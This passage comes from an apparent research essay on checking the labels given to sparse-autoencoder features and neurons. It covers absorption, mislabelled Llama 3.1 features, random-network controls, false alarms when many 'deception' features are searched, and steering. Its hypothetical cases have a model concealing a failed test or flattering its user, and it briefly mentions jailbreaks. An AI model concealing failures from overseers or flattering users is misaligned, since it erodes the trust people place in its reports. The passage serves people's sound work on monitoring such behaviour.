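Switching off the "short" feature weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the "short" feature's direction that represented starting with S. So the information was still there, but the more specific feature carried it, a pattern the researchers call feature absorption.

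The sparsity penalty can cause a feature to stay off for a word that fits its label. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for the word "short" is (0, 1). The word "sun" has the activation (1, 0). The word "short" also starts with S, so its activation is (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild (1, 1) from two features, each at a strength of 1, for a total of 2. It could also learn the direction (0.71, 0.71) for its "short" feature and use only that feature, at a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller, so training favours the single feature. The "starts with S" feature then stays off for "short" and on for "sun".

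This can happen whenever a specific concept always comes with a more general one. Chanin and colleagues showed it in a simulation with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged them as described above. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. They then found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other people had trained. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer active at a time, so training a larger SAE is unlikely to fix it.

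The usual tests would not reveal any of this. Specificity is measured only on passages where a feature is active, so a feature can score perfectly and still miss most of the cases its label covers. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active features tended to produce first-letter features that were seldom wrong when active but often inactive when they should have been active. SAEs with many active features tended to produce features that missed fewer cases but were more often active on the wrong ones. No SAE did as well as a simple classifier trained on the same activations.

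Chanin and colleagues' measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature has by far the largest effect. They measured it on features for first letters, though, and the rate may be different for social concepts. Social concepts do seem to have a similar structure. Every phishing email is deceptive, for example, so an SAE with a feature for phishing emails could reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving its "deception" feature off for them. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case in which researchers would need to know that a feature covers the whole concept.

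A researcher can check a label by collecting varied examples of what it names and seeing which ones fail to activate the feature. The invented "lying" feature discussed earlier missed 210 of 300 passages about lying. If the missed passages all concern perjury or forged cheques, the researcher can look for narrower features that are active on those passages and monitor them too.

### Mislabelled features in Llama 3.1

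Ronge and colleagues did checks like these by hand. To test features of Llama 3.1 that already had automatic labels, they wrote short texts, including some on neighbouring subjects and single words without context. The coffee feature that was active on "coffin" was one of several failures.

| Automatic label | What the test texts revealed |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | Also active on "coffin" |
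| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Also active on a photographer's exposure settings |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Active on "cup of poison" but silent on "coffee" alone |
| "words related to coffee" | Among the coffee terms tested, active only on "frappuccino" and "arabica" |

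The Morocco feature seems to respond to the letters "mor", much as the coffee feature does to "coff". People write about coffee far more often than about coffins, so the passages a language model used to write the label may well have mentioned no coffins. Checking the feature separately on obituaries would have exposed the mistake.

The drinks feature is a less clear failure. It responds mainly to words that follow "cup of" or "drank", so "something that somebody drinks" would be a good label for it, and that label would also cover poison. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that when a label fails, they cannot always tell whether the feature mixes several concepts or the label describes it badly.

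Sometimes even the strongest activation has nothing to do with the label. A feature labelled "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques" reached its listed maximum on the marker that opens every text, before any words appear. Researchers often express a feature's strength as a share of its maximum, and a maximum like this one makes every ordinary activation look weak.

Labels can also fail to distinguish one feature from another. Five features in a single layer had labels that referred to coffee in different ways, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each label, the researchers chose ten terms that should suit it best, including "WiFi" for the café feature. The labels were a poor guide to which feature would be most active on each term.

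Other labels held up. A feature for regret, mourning and sadness was active on the expected words, as was one for phrases such as "would have". The most reliable coffee feature became more active as the test sentences came closer to the subject of coffee, and it worked in German and Japanese. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show what can go wrong and did not have the resources for a representative sample, so their results cannot be used to estimate the share of labels that are wrong. The results show that a few minutes with well-chosen test sentences can find errors that the automatic procedure missed.

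### When the check is mistaken

A good label can also fail a check because the person or program doing the checking has missed what the cases have in common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active on prompts about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description based on when the neuron is active does not mention the name, and without it the pairing looks as arbitrary as a topic about land grants and Mark Twain.

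Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks mistakes like this misled much of the field. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that most neurons have a meaning people can understand, and that researchers turned to SAEs partly because weak tools had made neurons look incoherent. Some of the evidence he now rejects came from a project he started at OpenAI, which found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

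His new figures are very different. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He also retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier from the early days of the field, with newer design improvements but the same size and data. At least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret, up from almost none.

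One of his examples is a neuron for the *Titanic*. A tool reported that the neuron also had unrelated functions, but inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. The neuron also activated weakly on stories about other voyages and about steam engines. In a check like the one in the invented example, the label "Titanic" would fit few of these weak cases, while "sea voyages and the steam age" might fit most. A researcher whose label fails should therefore look for a better one before concluding that the component responds to unrelated things.

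This advice carries a risk that Schmidt had already pointed out. If he had noticed that one topic contained both Atlantic shipping and Pacific whaling, he might have invented a story to connect them, since "everything is connected, somehow". Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explanation is convincing because researchers can now watch neurons develop during training, and without that record it would be only a plausible guess. Anyone who widens a label to cover the misfits should test the new label on passages that weren't used to choose it.

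Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a particular label can be wrong. A reader who learns that the "Titanic neuron" was active will be misled if the passage was about steam engines, though it may make sense for one neuron to respond to both.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells interpretability products and announced a Series B funding round in February 2026. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. He says his percentages depend on how weak a case one includes and on what counts as one thing. The same choices moved the invented label's score between 15% and 95%.

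A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in these sub-networks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. This supports giving weak activations less weight when judging a label, but not ignoring them, since a small average increase could conceal a large effect on a rare kind of text. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model could also tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which contains few of the near misses that would show a label is too broad. Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons do have several meanings.

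Researchers outside Anthropic have found some support for the return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, though a sparse description can still have bad labels. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword searches and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

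The results may also depend on the type of model. Cammarata says mixture-of-experts models and ordinary "dense" ones seem roughly similar, but Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models were consistently less likely to have several meanings. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models against the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. In Gemma 3, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, so interpreting one token could require reading a great many labels. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted before they reached the neurons. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated that test on Goodfire's model,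 or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

The objection closest to the BERT study is that the results depend on the dataset. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection of text until researchers compared the collections. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and argues that an explanation should be judged by how well it holds on unfamiliar text. testingthewaters proposes further tests on nonsense, on patterns a model must learn from the prompt, on the standing instructions developers give their models, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. A safety report is likely to draw on standing instructions and jailbreaks, so a label that has passed its checks on ordinary web pages needs checking again on those.

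## Guarding against confirmation bias and chance

Reading weaker passages and new kinds of text will expose many bad labels, but the person judging whether each passage fits usually knows the label and may want it to be right. Researchers who search through thousands of features will also find some that match their suspicions by chance. Shadrova thinks topic models are especially prone to both mistakes.

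### Shadrova's argument

Apophenia is the tendency to see meaningful patterns in random material, such as animals in clouds. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept whatever fits one's expectations. Shadrova's case that topic models encourage both goes roughly like this:

1. Scholars have no agreed definition of a topic, so they can't say in advance what a correct one would look like.
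2. Many different models fit the same collection of texts, and nobody can compare more than a few of them.
3. Scholars can rarely check the topics against anything outside the texts.
4. The result therefore depends on the scholar's interpretation, which is open to apophenia and confirmation bias.

She supports the second premise with a calculation. If a scholar considers five numbers of topics, from 100 to 200 in steps of 25, and 10,000 words from which the program could start, there are 50,000 potentially different models. Comparing just 50 of them would mean looking at 1,225 pairs and would leave 99.9% of the models unexamined. The calculation is loose, because the usual version of LDA starts by assigning every word to a topic at random, not from a single word, and many starts lead to similar models. But small changes can matter. Shadrova cites a study of over 3,000 German constitutional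 court decisions in which adding ten texts changed the topics massively.

Analysts commonly try different numbers of topics until the results look coherent. Shadrova objects that this encourages them to stop at the model that best matches what they already believed. They may also overlook words that don't fit. In her invented example, a topic consists of "news", "journalist", "TV", six more words about the media, and "cat". Most people would call it a media topic and ignore "cat", but every "cat" that the program assigned to the topic still counts towards the media's share of the collection.

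On the third premise, she argues that coherence ratings can show that a model is passable, but not that it is better than the thousands of models nobody has looked at. Reading the texts is a stronger check and can overturn a label. She reports that Gillings and Hardie labelled twenty topics both by eye and by close reading, and only one pair of labels matched. They labelled one topic "community" by eye and "terrorism" after close reading.

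The first premise is partly true of neural networks. Researchers don't agree on what a feature should correspond to, but they can define a narrower claim, such as that a feature is active just before the model makes a false statement. The second premise is fully true, since the features depend on the SAE's size, the penalty, the training text and the random starting values. The third is much weaker for networks, because researchers can give a network new text, change its parts, or build an untrained copy. Shadrova's conclusion therefore applies to a feature label mainly when nobody has run such tests.

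### How readers settle on a label

Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, studied how people get from a list of words to a label. They ran MALLET on research papers about language technology, US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017, and questions about software design from a programmers' website, and chose five topics from each collection. Thirty-six people, most with some knowledge of the subject, each saw the 25 most probable words of five topics. They wrote a label for each topic and explained their choice, which produced 180 labels with reasons. They also rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with ten statements such as "Others will have similar interpretations".

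One Senate topic began "freedom religious american history rights government" and included "cuba", "war" and "cuban" further down. One reader started from the top two words, called the topic "Religious Freedom in American Government" and wasn't sure that Cuba belonged. Another started from "Cuban", "America", "war" and "freedom", called it "Spanish-American War" and was confused by the words about religion. The second label is understandable given those starting words, but it's probably wrong, since senators in 2015 had more reason to talk about restoring relations with Cuba than about a war in 1898.

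Hingmire and colleagues explain such differences by anchoring and adjustment, an idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington stopped being president might start from 1776, the year of American independence, and adjust forward. Similarly, a reader of a topic starts from a few words that stand out, then fits the other words around them or dismisses those words, so the label remains biased towards the starting point.

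A word can stand out because it is familiar, has been in the news, or is near the top of the list. One reader of a topic about logic said they might have chosen a different label if another term had come first, though a second reader said the order made little difference. The researchers had told readers when the Senate speeches were made, but one reader still labelled a topic about foreign policy "Ukraine and Russian Conflict", citing the current war. Another labelled a topic about Zika, abortion and Planned Parenthood "African Aid".

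The theory is plausible, but the study did not test it experimentally. The theory emerged when one of the researchers sorted the 180 explanations into themes. Readers may not know why they chose a label, and a researcher who expects anchoring could probably find it in many of their explanations. A better test would be to show the same words in different orders to different people and compare their labels. Hingmire and colleagues say their computational version of the theory needs rigorous testing.

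If the theory is right, it should apply to features too. Someone who reads a feature's top-activating examples in order might start from the first one or the most alarming one. The examples for the "secrecy or discreetness" feature included secret court orders and an anonymous gift to a synagogue. A safety researcher may well start from the court orders and treat the gift as a harmless exception.

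### Whether a language model is a more neutral reader

Using a language model to label features should remove some confirmation bias, because the model can follow the same instructions for every feature and has no stake in the result unless the request gives it one. The person who reads through thousands of labels and picks out the ones about deception still brings their own bias.

Using a language model may also hide disagreement among readers. Hingmire and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate how closely related each topic's words were, from 1 to 3. When they told it about the collection, it gave an average of 3 to both the topic on religion and Cuba and a topic on student loans. But people's ratings of the ten statements agreed very well for student loans (a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect) and poorly for religion and Cuba (0.45). GPT-3.5 is an old model, and rating words isn't the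 same task as labelling them, but a single rating from one model still can't show how much readers would differ.

The study did not test whether language models anchor on a few salient words as people seem to, but such models can find patterns that aren't there. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to label the features of networks that had learned nothing, because their weights had been set at random. In the passages printed for one feature, the active word is "Stark", as in the town of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the comic-book hero Tony Stark. Llama labelled this feature as being about people or entities "possessing or having authority over something".

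Perhaps Llama supplied a theme because it was asked for one. Researchers could allow the answer "no clear pattern" and ask for the label several times, shuffling the passages each time. If the label changes with the order of the passages, they should not rely heavily on it.

### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues wanted to know whether the usual scores for feature labels would reveal that a network had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

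| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully randomised | They replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size |
| Partly randomised | They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input |
| Untrained | They used the model's weights from before training began |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

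The main SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The researchers drew 100 features at random from each SAE and had Llama label them. To test a label, they gave Llama passages with certain words marked and asked whether those were the words that activated the feature. The score is the chance that Llama ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect label gives 1.

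In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed activations about as well in many of the random networks as in the trained ones. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the features come from anything the network learned.

The result depends on the model. Heap and colleagues found that random networks scored lower than trained ones in the smallest Pythia models, and that the gap narrowed in larger ones. Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model found a clear difference between trained and random networks, and another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case, because a concept like "serendipitous" is rare and has its own word, whereas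 useful concepts in chess need not be rare.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that comparisons like this should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions, because it tested a great many places without allowing for some passing by chance.

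They produced similar results with BERT. They gave it random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and found parts of its activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove those correlations. They are more worried by results the correction doesn't remove, which are much better than guessing but no better than a random network would give.

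To detect such results, they propose running the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. With 100 copies, it is about 0.0099.

They tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some piece of information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT could tell positive reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. A third test used Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and its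 final layers clearly beat the random networks.

These were tests of probes, so the p-values don't transfer to SAE features. But researchers could apply the same procedure to a safety claim. Suppose they find 12 features in a model that they label "deception". They could train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model, label its features in the same way, and look for "deception" again. If they found 10, the original 12 would be weak evidence of what the model had learned. If they found none, or only features for single words such as "lie", the claim would be more convincing. Training more SAEs on a large model takes a lot of compute, but Méloux and colleagues list controls that need less, such as randomising one block of the network or shuffling the categories that a probe has to predict.

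### What a random network passes on

It would be a mistake to conclude that the features of random networks are pure noise. The text that goes into the network has a great deal of structure, and random weights preserve much of it. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few directions, as SAE researchers assume:

x = Dz

The columns of D are the directions, and z lists their strengths, most of which are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a table of random weights, W, gives

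Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths are the same, so an SAE could recover them about as well after the random layer as before it. Real networks do more than multiply, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that a random network may even make the structure easier for an SAE to find.

This explains the "Stark" feature. Even in a fully randomised network, the token "Stark" has the same vector every time it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. In the noise control, its vector is different each time, and the scores fall to about chance.

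Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about parts of speech. A layer that doesn't beat the random copies may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token vectors. The margin over random networks measures what the trained network has added, whereas a comparison with guessing also counts what was already in the input.

A label for a feature in a random network may correctly describe what the feature responds to, for example that it is active on "Stark", but the label can't support the claim that the network has learned a concept and uses it.

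Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate trained from random networks better than the label scores did. For each feature, they took the passages that activate it most and calculated the share of its total activation that fell on each distinct token. They used the entropy of those shares, −Σ p log p, as the measure. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight.

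In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, and some features were spread over many tokens and still had accurate labels. In random networks, it tended to stay low. Features active on more tokens usually had worse labels, presumably because the tokens had little in common. The researchers call entropy only a rough sign of how abstract a feature is, but it suggests quickly checking how varied a feature's examples are. A random network might also produce a "secrecy" feature that is active only on the token "secret", but it is much less likely to produce one that is active on a whispered conversation, a sealed envelope and a false name.

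Heap and colleagues found that the usual scores don't show whether SAEs find learned features in trained networks, though they stress that they have not shown that SAEs fail to do so. A safety report that gives a high average score for its labels therefore needs other evidence that the features it cites reflect learning.

### Repeating the run

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it again on the same data can produce different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported this in their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If a report relies on a feature that appears in only one of several equally good SAEs, the feature may reflect that SAE more than the model.

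Researchers who study topic models have measured the same problem. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle and colleagues ran MALLET and four neural topic models ten times each on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of congressional bills. In the main experiment, they changed both the settings and the random start between runs. They matched each topic in one run with the most similar topic in another and measured how much the two word rankings differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

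For 50 topics on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 15,000 words, the average distance was 0.32 for MALLET and 0.63 for a neural model called D-VAE. A topic about storms illustrates the difference. In all the printed MALLET runs, the top words include "tropical", "storm", "hurricane" and "winds". One D-VAE run had "tropical mph storm hurricane winds", while the most distant run had "dvorak", "southwestward" and "dissipation". A person might label the first D-VAE list "hurricanes" and the second "meteorological reports", though both are about weather. MALLET was also steadier in most cases when only the random start changed.

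Hoyle and colleagues then combined the ten runs into an ensemble by pooling their topics, grouping similar ones, and averaging each group into a new topic. They tested the ensemble by comparing how it sorted the documents with categories that people had assigned. Across 400 combinations of model, collection, settings and measure, the ensemble did better than the median run 97% of the time and always beat the worst. An analyst who runs a model only once cannot tell whether that run is one of the bad ones.

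SAE researchers could do something similar by training several SAEs from different random starting weights and checking whether a feature has a close match in each. Two features match if they are active on the same passages and have nearly the same direction. A "deception" feature that appears in nine out of ten SAEs probably isn't an accident of the starting weights.

Agreement between runs doesn't make the label right, because a program can put Atlantic merchants and Pacific whalers into one topic every time. Hoyle and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient for a good analysis. Even "necessary" may be too strong for features. A second SAE might divide one feature into three narrower ones, all of them accurate, leaving the original without a match. A missing match therefore doesn't prove that the feature was meaningless, but it is a reason to look at what replaced it.

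Researchers can also test the same component on new text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports how the scores of individual weights, the single connections in a network, changed on fresh samples of text. In models trained to have few connections, real differences between weights accounted for 85% to 90% of the variation in scores. In an ordinary model, they accounted for barely half, and the rest came from the choice of sample. The study scored weights, not SAE features, but the same lesson applies to picking the best-scoring labels. If only half the variation is real, a label that scores 0.2 above average can be expected to score only about 0.1 above average on new text. Researchers should therefore choose labels on one sample and report their scores on another.

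### Searching many features for a suspicious one

The salmon experiment went wrong because the analysis tested many places in the brain. A researcher who searches a transcript for problems can make the same mistake by testing many features.

Suppose an SAE has 200 features with suspicious-sounding labels, such as "lying" and "hiding evidence". For each feature, a researcher finds the 99th percentile of its strength, a level it reaches on only 1% of ordinary transcripts. On average, two of the 200 features will reach that level in any ordinary transcript. If the researcher then reports only that the "hiding evidence" feature passed its 99th percentile in a certain conversation, the result can sound like something that happens by chance once in a hundred conversations, even if the researcher checked all 200 features to find it.

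Suppose each of 200 features passes a test on 1% of ordinary transcripts. A pass would be notable if the researcher had chosen that feature before looking. But if the researcher checked all 200 and reported the one that passed, the result should be judged by how often at least one would pass. If the features are independent, the chance that none does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so at least one will pass on about 87% of ordinary transcripts. On average, two will. About a third of ordinary transcripts will have three or more, and a report could easily present those as several pieces of evidence for the same conclusion.

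The table shows how the problem grows with the number of features, and how rarely each feature would have to pass to keep the overall false-alarm rate at about 5%.

| Features searched | Ordinary transcripts on which at least one passes its 99th percentile | How often each could pass if the overall rate is to be about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 87% | 0.025% |

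With 200 features, each could exceed its limit on only one ordinary transcript in 4,000. Setting limits that strict would take tens of thousands of ordinary transcripts.

Real features aren't independent. A "lying" feature and a "hiding evidence" feature will often be active on the same text, which lowers the 87% chance of at least one alarm. If all 200 features always raised alarms together, the chance would be 1%. The researcher can measure the actual rate by running the same search on 1,000 ordinary transcripts and counting how many produce at least one alarm. If 400 do, an alarm in the suspicious transcript is weak evidence. This count also accounts for any other flexibility in the search, provided that the researcher searches the ordinary transcripts just as hard.

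It also matters whether the percentile is calculated over tokens or transcripts. If a feature passes its limit on 1% of tokens instead of 1% of transcripts, a conversation of 1,000 tokens will include ten such tokens on average. A single feature would then be nearly certain to pass its 99th percentile at some point in a long conversation, even before anyone searched the other 199 features.

Readers can correct for a search only if they know how many features the researchers examined, how they chose the suspicious ones, and whether they chose them before or after seeing the transcript. Someone who has read a conversation in which a model flatters its user will search for flattery, and after reading one in which it hides a mistake will search for concealment. In either case, the 200 features may look like the obvious ones to check.

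### Blind labels and predictions in advance

Blinding a reader means withholding information that could bias their judgement. Bolukbasi and colleagues blinded the readers in their BERT study. Those readers reported patterns even in random sentences, which gave a measure of how often people see patterns by chance. Chang's word-intrusion test is also blind.

A safety team could mix the passages for 20 suspected "deception" features with those for 40 others, some of them from a randomised network, and ask people to label all 60 without knowing which are which. If the labellers mention deception for 15 of the 20 and one of the 40, the suspicion has some support. If they also mention it for 12 of the 40, they are probably too ready to see deception. But blinding can't hide the subject of a passage, so anyone who reads ten passages about liars will know what the feature is supposed to be about.

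Blinding would be more useful at the next stage, when someone decides whether the model behaved deceptively in a conversation. A person who knows that the "deception" feature was active may interpret an honest mistake as a lie. The judges should therefore classify all the transcripts without seeing the feature strengths, before anyone compares their classifications with those strengths.

Hingmire and colleagues would rather report the labeller's perspective than try to remove it. They propose "topic cards" stating who labelled a topic and why, how the topic was useful, what instructions any language model received, and how far the results depend on the interpretation. They don't think disagreement makes a topic bad, since a linguist and a physicist may have good reasons to label the same words differently. That is reasonable for interpreting a collection of speeches. But a claim that a feature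 reveals when a model is lying can be false whatever the labeller's perspective, so reporting that perspective isn't enough to support it.

Writing down predictions in advance makes it harder to adjust a claim to fit the results. Shadrova similarly says that scholars should describe the groups of words that would indicate a topic before they run the analysis. She discusses a study of research on science in China in which the computer's clusters agreed well with an expert's account of the field. The expert already knew the texts and interpreted the clusters afterwards, so confirmation bias may partly explain the agreement.

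Researchers might write down a prediction that the "hiding evidence" feature's activation will pass its 99th percentile in at least 30 of 50 new conversations in which the model conceals a failed test, and in no more than 5 of 50 similar conversations in which it reports the failure. They would also write down how they will decide what counts as concealment. If the feature passed that level in 12 of the first group and 10 of the second, they would have to report that the prediction had failed. Without a written prediction, they might have described the 12 as examples of the feature at work.

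Automatic scoring already includes a limited version of this, since a label has to predict activations on passages its author didn't see. Psychologists and social scientists go further. After many of their published findings turned out to be false positives, they began to register their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and some journals now review a study's plan before its results exist. Méloux and colleagues list preregistration among the practices that interpretability researchers could still adopt. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, so a researcher could browse features freely and register predictions only for the ones they mean to cite as evidence.

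## Testing a label by intervention

A prediction about when a feature will be active can be correct even if the feature has no effect on the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the feature and observe the output, which historians cannot do with a topic in an archive.

### How steering and ablation work

Steering means holding a feature at a chosen strength while the model runs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the method that Templeton and colleagues used:

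1. The model processes the text up to one layer, which gives an activation vector x for each token.
2. The SAE converts x into feature strengths and rebuilds it as x̂. The researcher saves the difference, x − x̂, so as not to lose what the SAE failed to capture.
3. The researcher replaces one feature's strength with a chosen number, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the altered strengths.
4. The researcher adds the saved difference back and passes the result to the next layer, which carries on as usual.

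Suppose a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 5 on a token whose activation is (3, 4.5). The SAE reconstructs the activation as (3, 4), leaving an error of (0, 0.5). Raising the strength to 25 gives (15, 20), or (15, 20.5) with the error added back. Setting the strength to zero, which is called ablation, leaves only the error. Its effect is usually measured by how far the probability of the model's next word falls.

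Ablation needs a separate run for every feature. With up to 300 features active on each token, a passage of 1,000 tokens could take 300,000 runs, so Templeton and colleagues used attribution, an estimate that takes less computation. Ronge and colleagues point to a footnote reporting that attribution predicted the effect of ablation much better than the feature's activation did. A feature's activation therefore seems a poor guide to its effect on the output, although people normally choose labels by looking at activation.

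An early example of steering used Anthropic's "transit infrastructure" feature. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, and its answer was to walk. When they held the feature at five times its highest observed strength, the answer was "Walk across the bridge", though there was no bridge in the question.

### From a changed output to a meaning

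Researchers sometimes treat such results as confirming the label. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, whom Ronge and colleagues quote, ran steering experiments in 2024 "to verify our feature interpretations". Jørgensen and Hansen write that successful steering would confirm the "ground truth" labels. The argument is:

1. If the label is right, raising the feature will change the output in the labelled way.
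2. Raising the feature does change the output in that way.
3. So the label is right.

If amplifying a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" makes a model mention a bridge, that is evidence for the label but not proof. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a bridge would be under other labels. If "transit infrastructure", "narrow crossings" and "bridges" all give a 90% chance of a bridge, the result doesn't help us choose between them. It does count against "cookery", which might lead to a bridge one time in a hundred. A more useful prompt would be one for which the labels predict different answers, such as a question about commuting in a flat city with no river. The answer should mention stations and bus lanes if the feature means "transit infrastructure", or a nonexistent bridge if it means "bridges".

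Setting a feature to five times its highest observed strength is also a problem, because it pushes the feature far outside its known range. Later layers then receive a vector unlike those they normally process, and the output may reflect this disturbance as much as the feature's meaning.

As with the secrecy feature and the plan to lie, even a clear result from modest steering shows only what effect the direction can have on Sonnet's output. To test whether Sonnet uses the feature when it isn't being steered, a researcher could find conversations in which it mentions a bridge unprompted, switch the feature off, and check whether Sonnet still mentions the bridge.

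The first premise can be false as well, since a feature may respond to a concept without being able to produce it. Sometimes a steering test fails because of a mistake in the experiment. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test on a small model in which the learned direction was the reverse of the true one. Steering therefore pushed the wrong way, and because a later step cut off negative values, the measured effect was exactly zero.

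### Steering Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues steered the Llama 3.1 features that they had tested for activation. Their steering coefficient sets how strongly they steer a feature, and a coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

| Feature's label | Prompt | Result at each coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | A part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil | 0: "100% Arabica coffee"; −2: "100% natural" |
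| "mentions of tennis and related terms" | "My favorite sport is" | 0: baseball; 1: soccer, then basketball; 2: tennis |
| "references to the effects of coffee on health" | "My favorite drink is" | 0: a margarita; 5: coffee; 6 and 8: hot tea, then coffee |
| "references to pigeons and airborne topics" | "An example for a bird is" | 0: hummingbird; 2, 5 and 10: American robin |

At a coefficient of 8, the health feature also began to damage the model's grammar. Other features needed a coefficient of 10 or more to have any effect. The regret and mourning feature worked well at 10, turning a prompt about the best thing that ever happened to someone into a sad story.

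Steering worked best in the middle layers of the network, tended to make the output chaotic in early ones and had little effect in late ones. Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 had the same label, "references to coffee", but affected the output differently. The feature mislabelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on photography. Turning it down reduced mentions of protection in advice about chemical experiments and removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings.

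Ronge and colleagues show only one short continuation per setting, generated with a fixed random seed, so the switch from baseball to soccer may mean only that a small intervention led the model to another common answer. Running each prompt a hundred times with different seeds would show whether a coefficient of 1 makes tennis more likely.

Durmus and colleagues found a "sweet spot" for 29 features, between −5 and 5 on their scale, in which steering did not significantly harm the model's score on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues object that steering a feature could leave the score unharmed simply because it has no effect on the model.

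### Labels that fit at one dose

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested whether a label that fits a feature at one steering strength still fits at another. One feature of Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B was most active on replies such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 replies at each strength.

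| Amount added along the feature's direction | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
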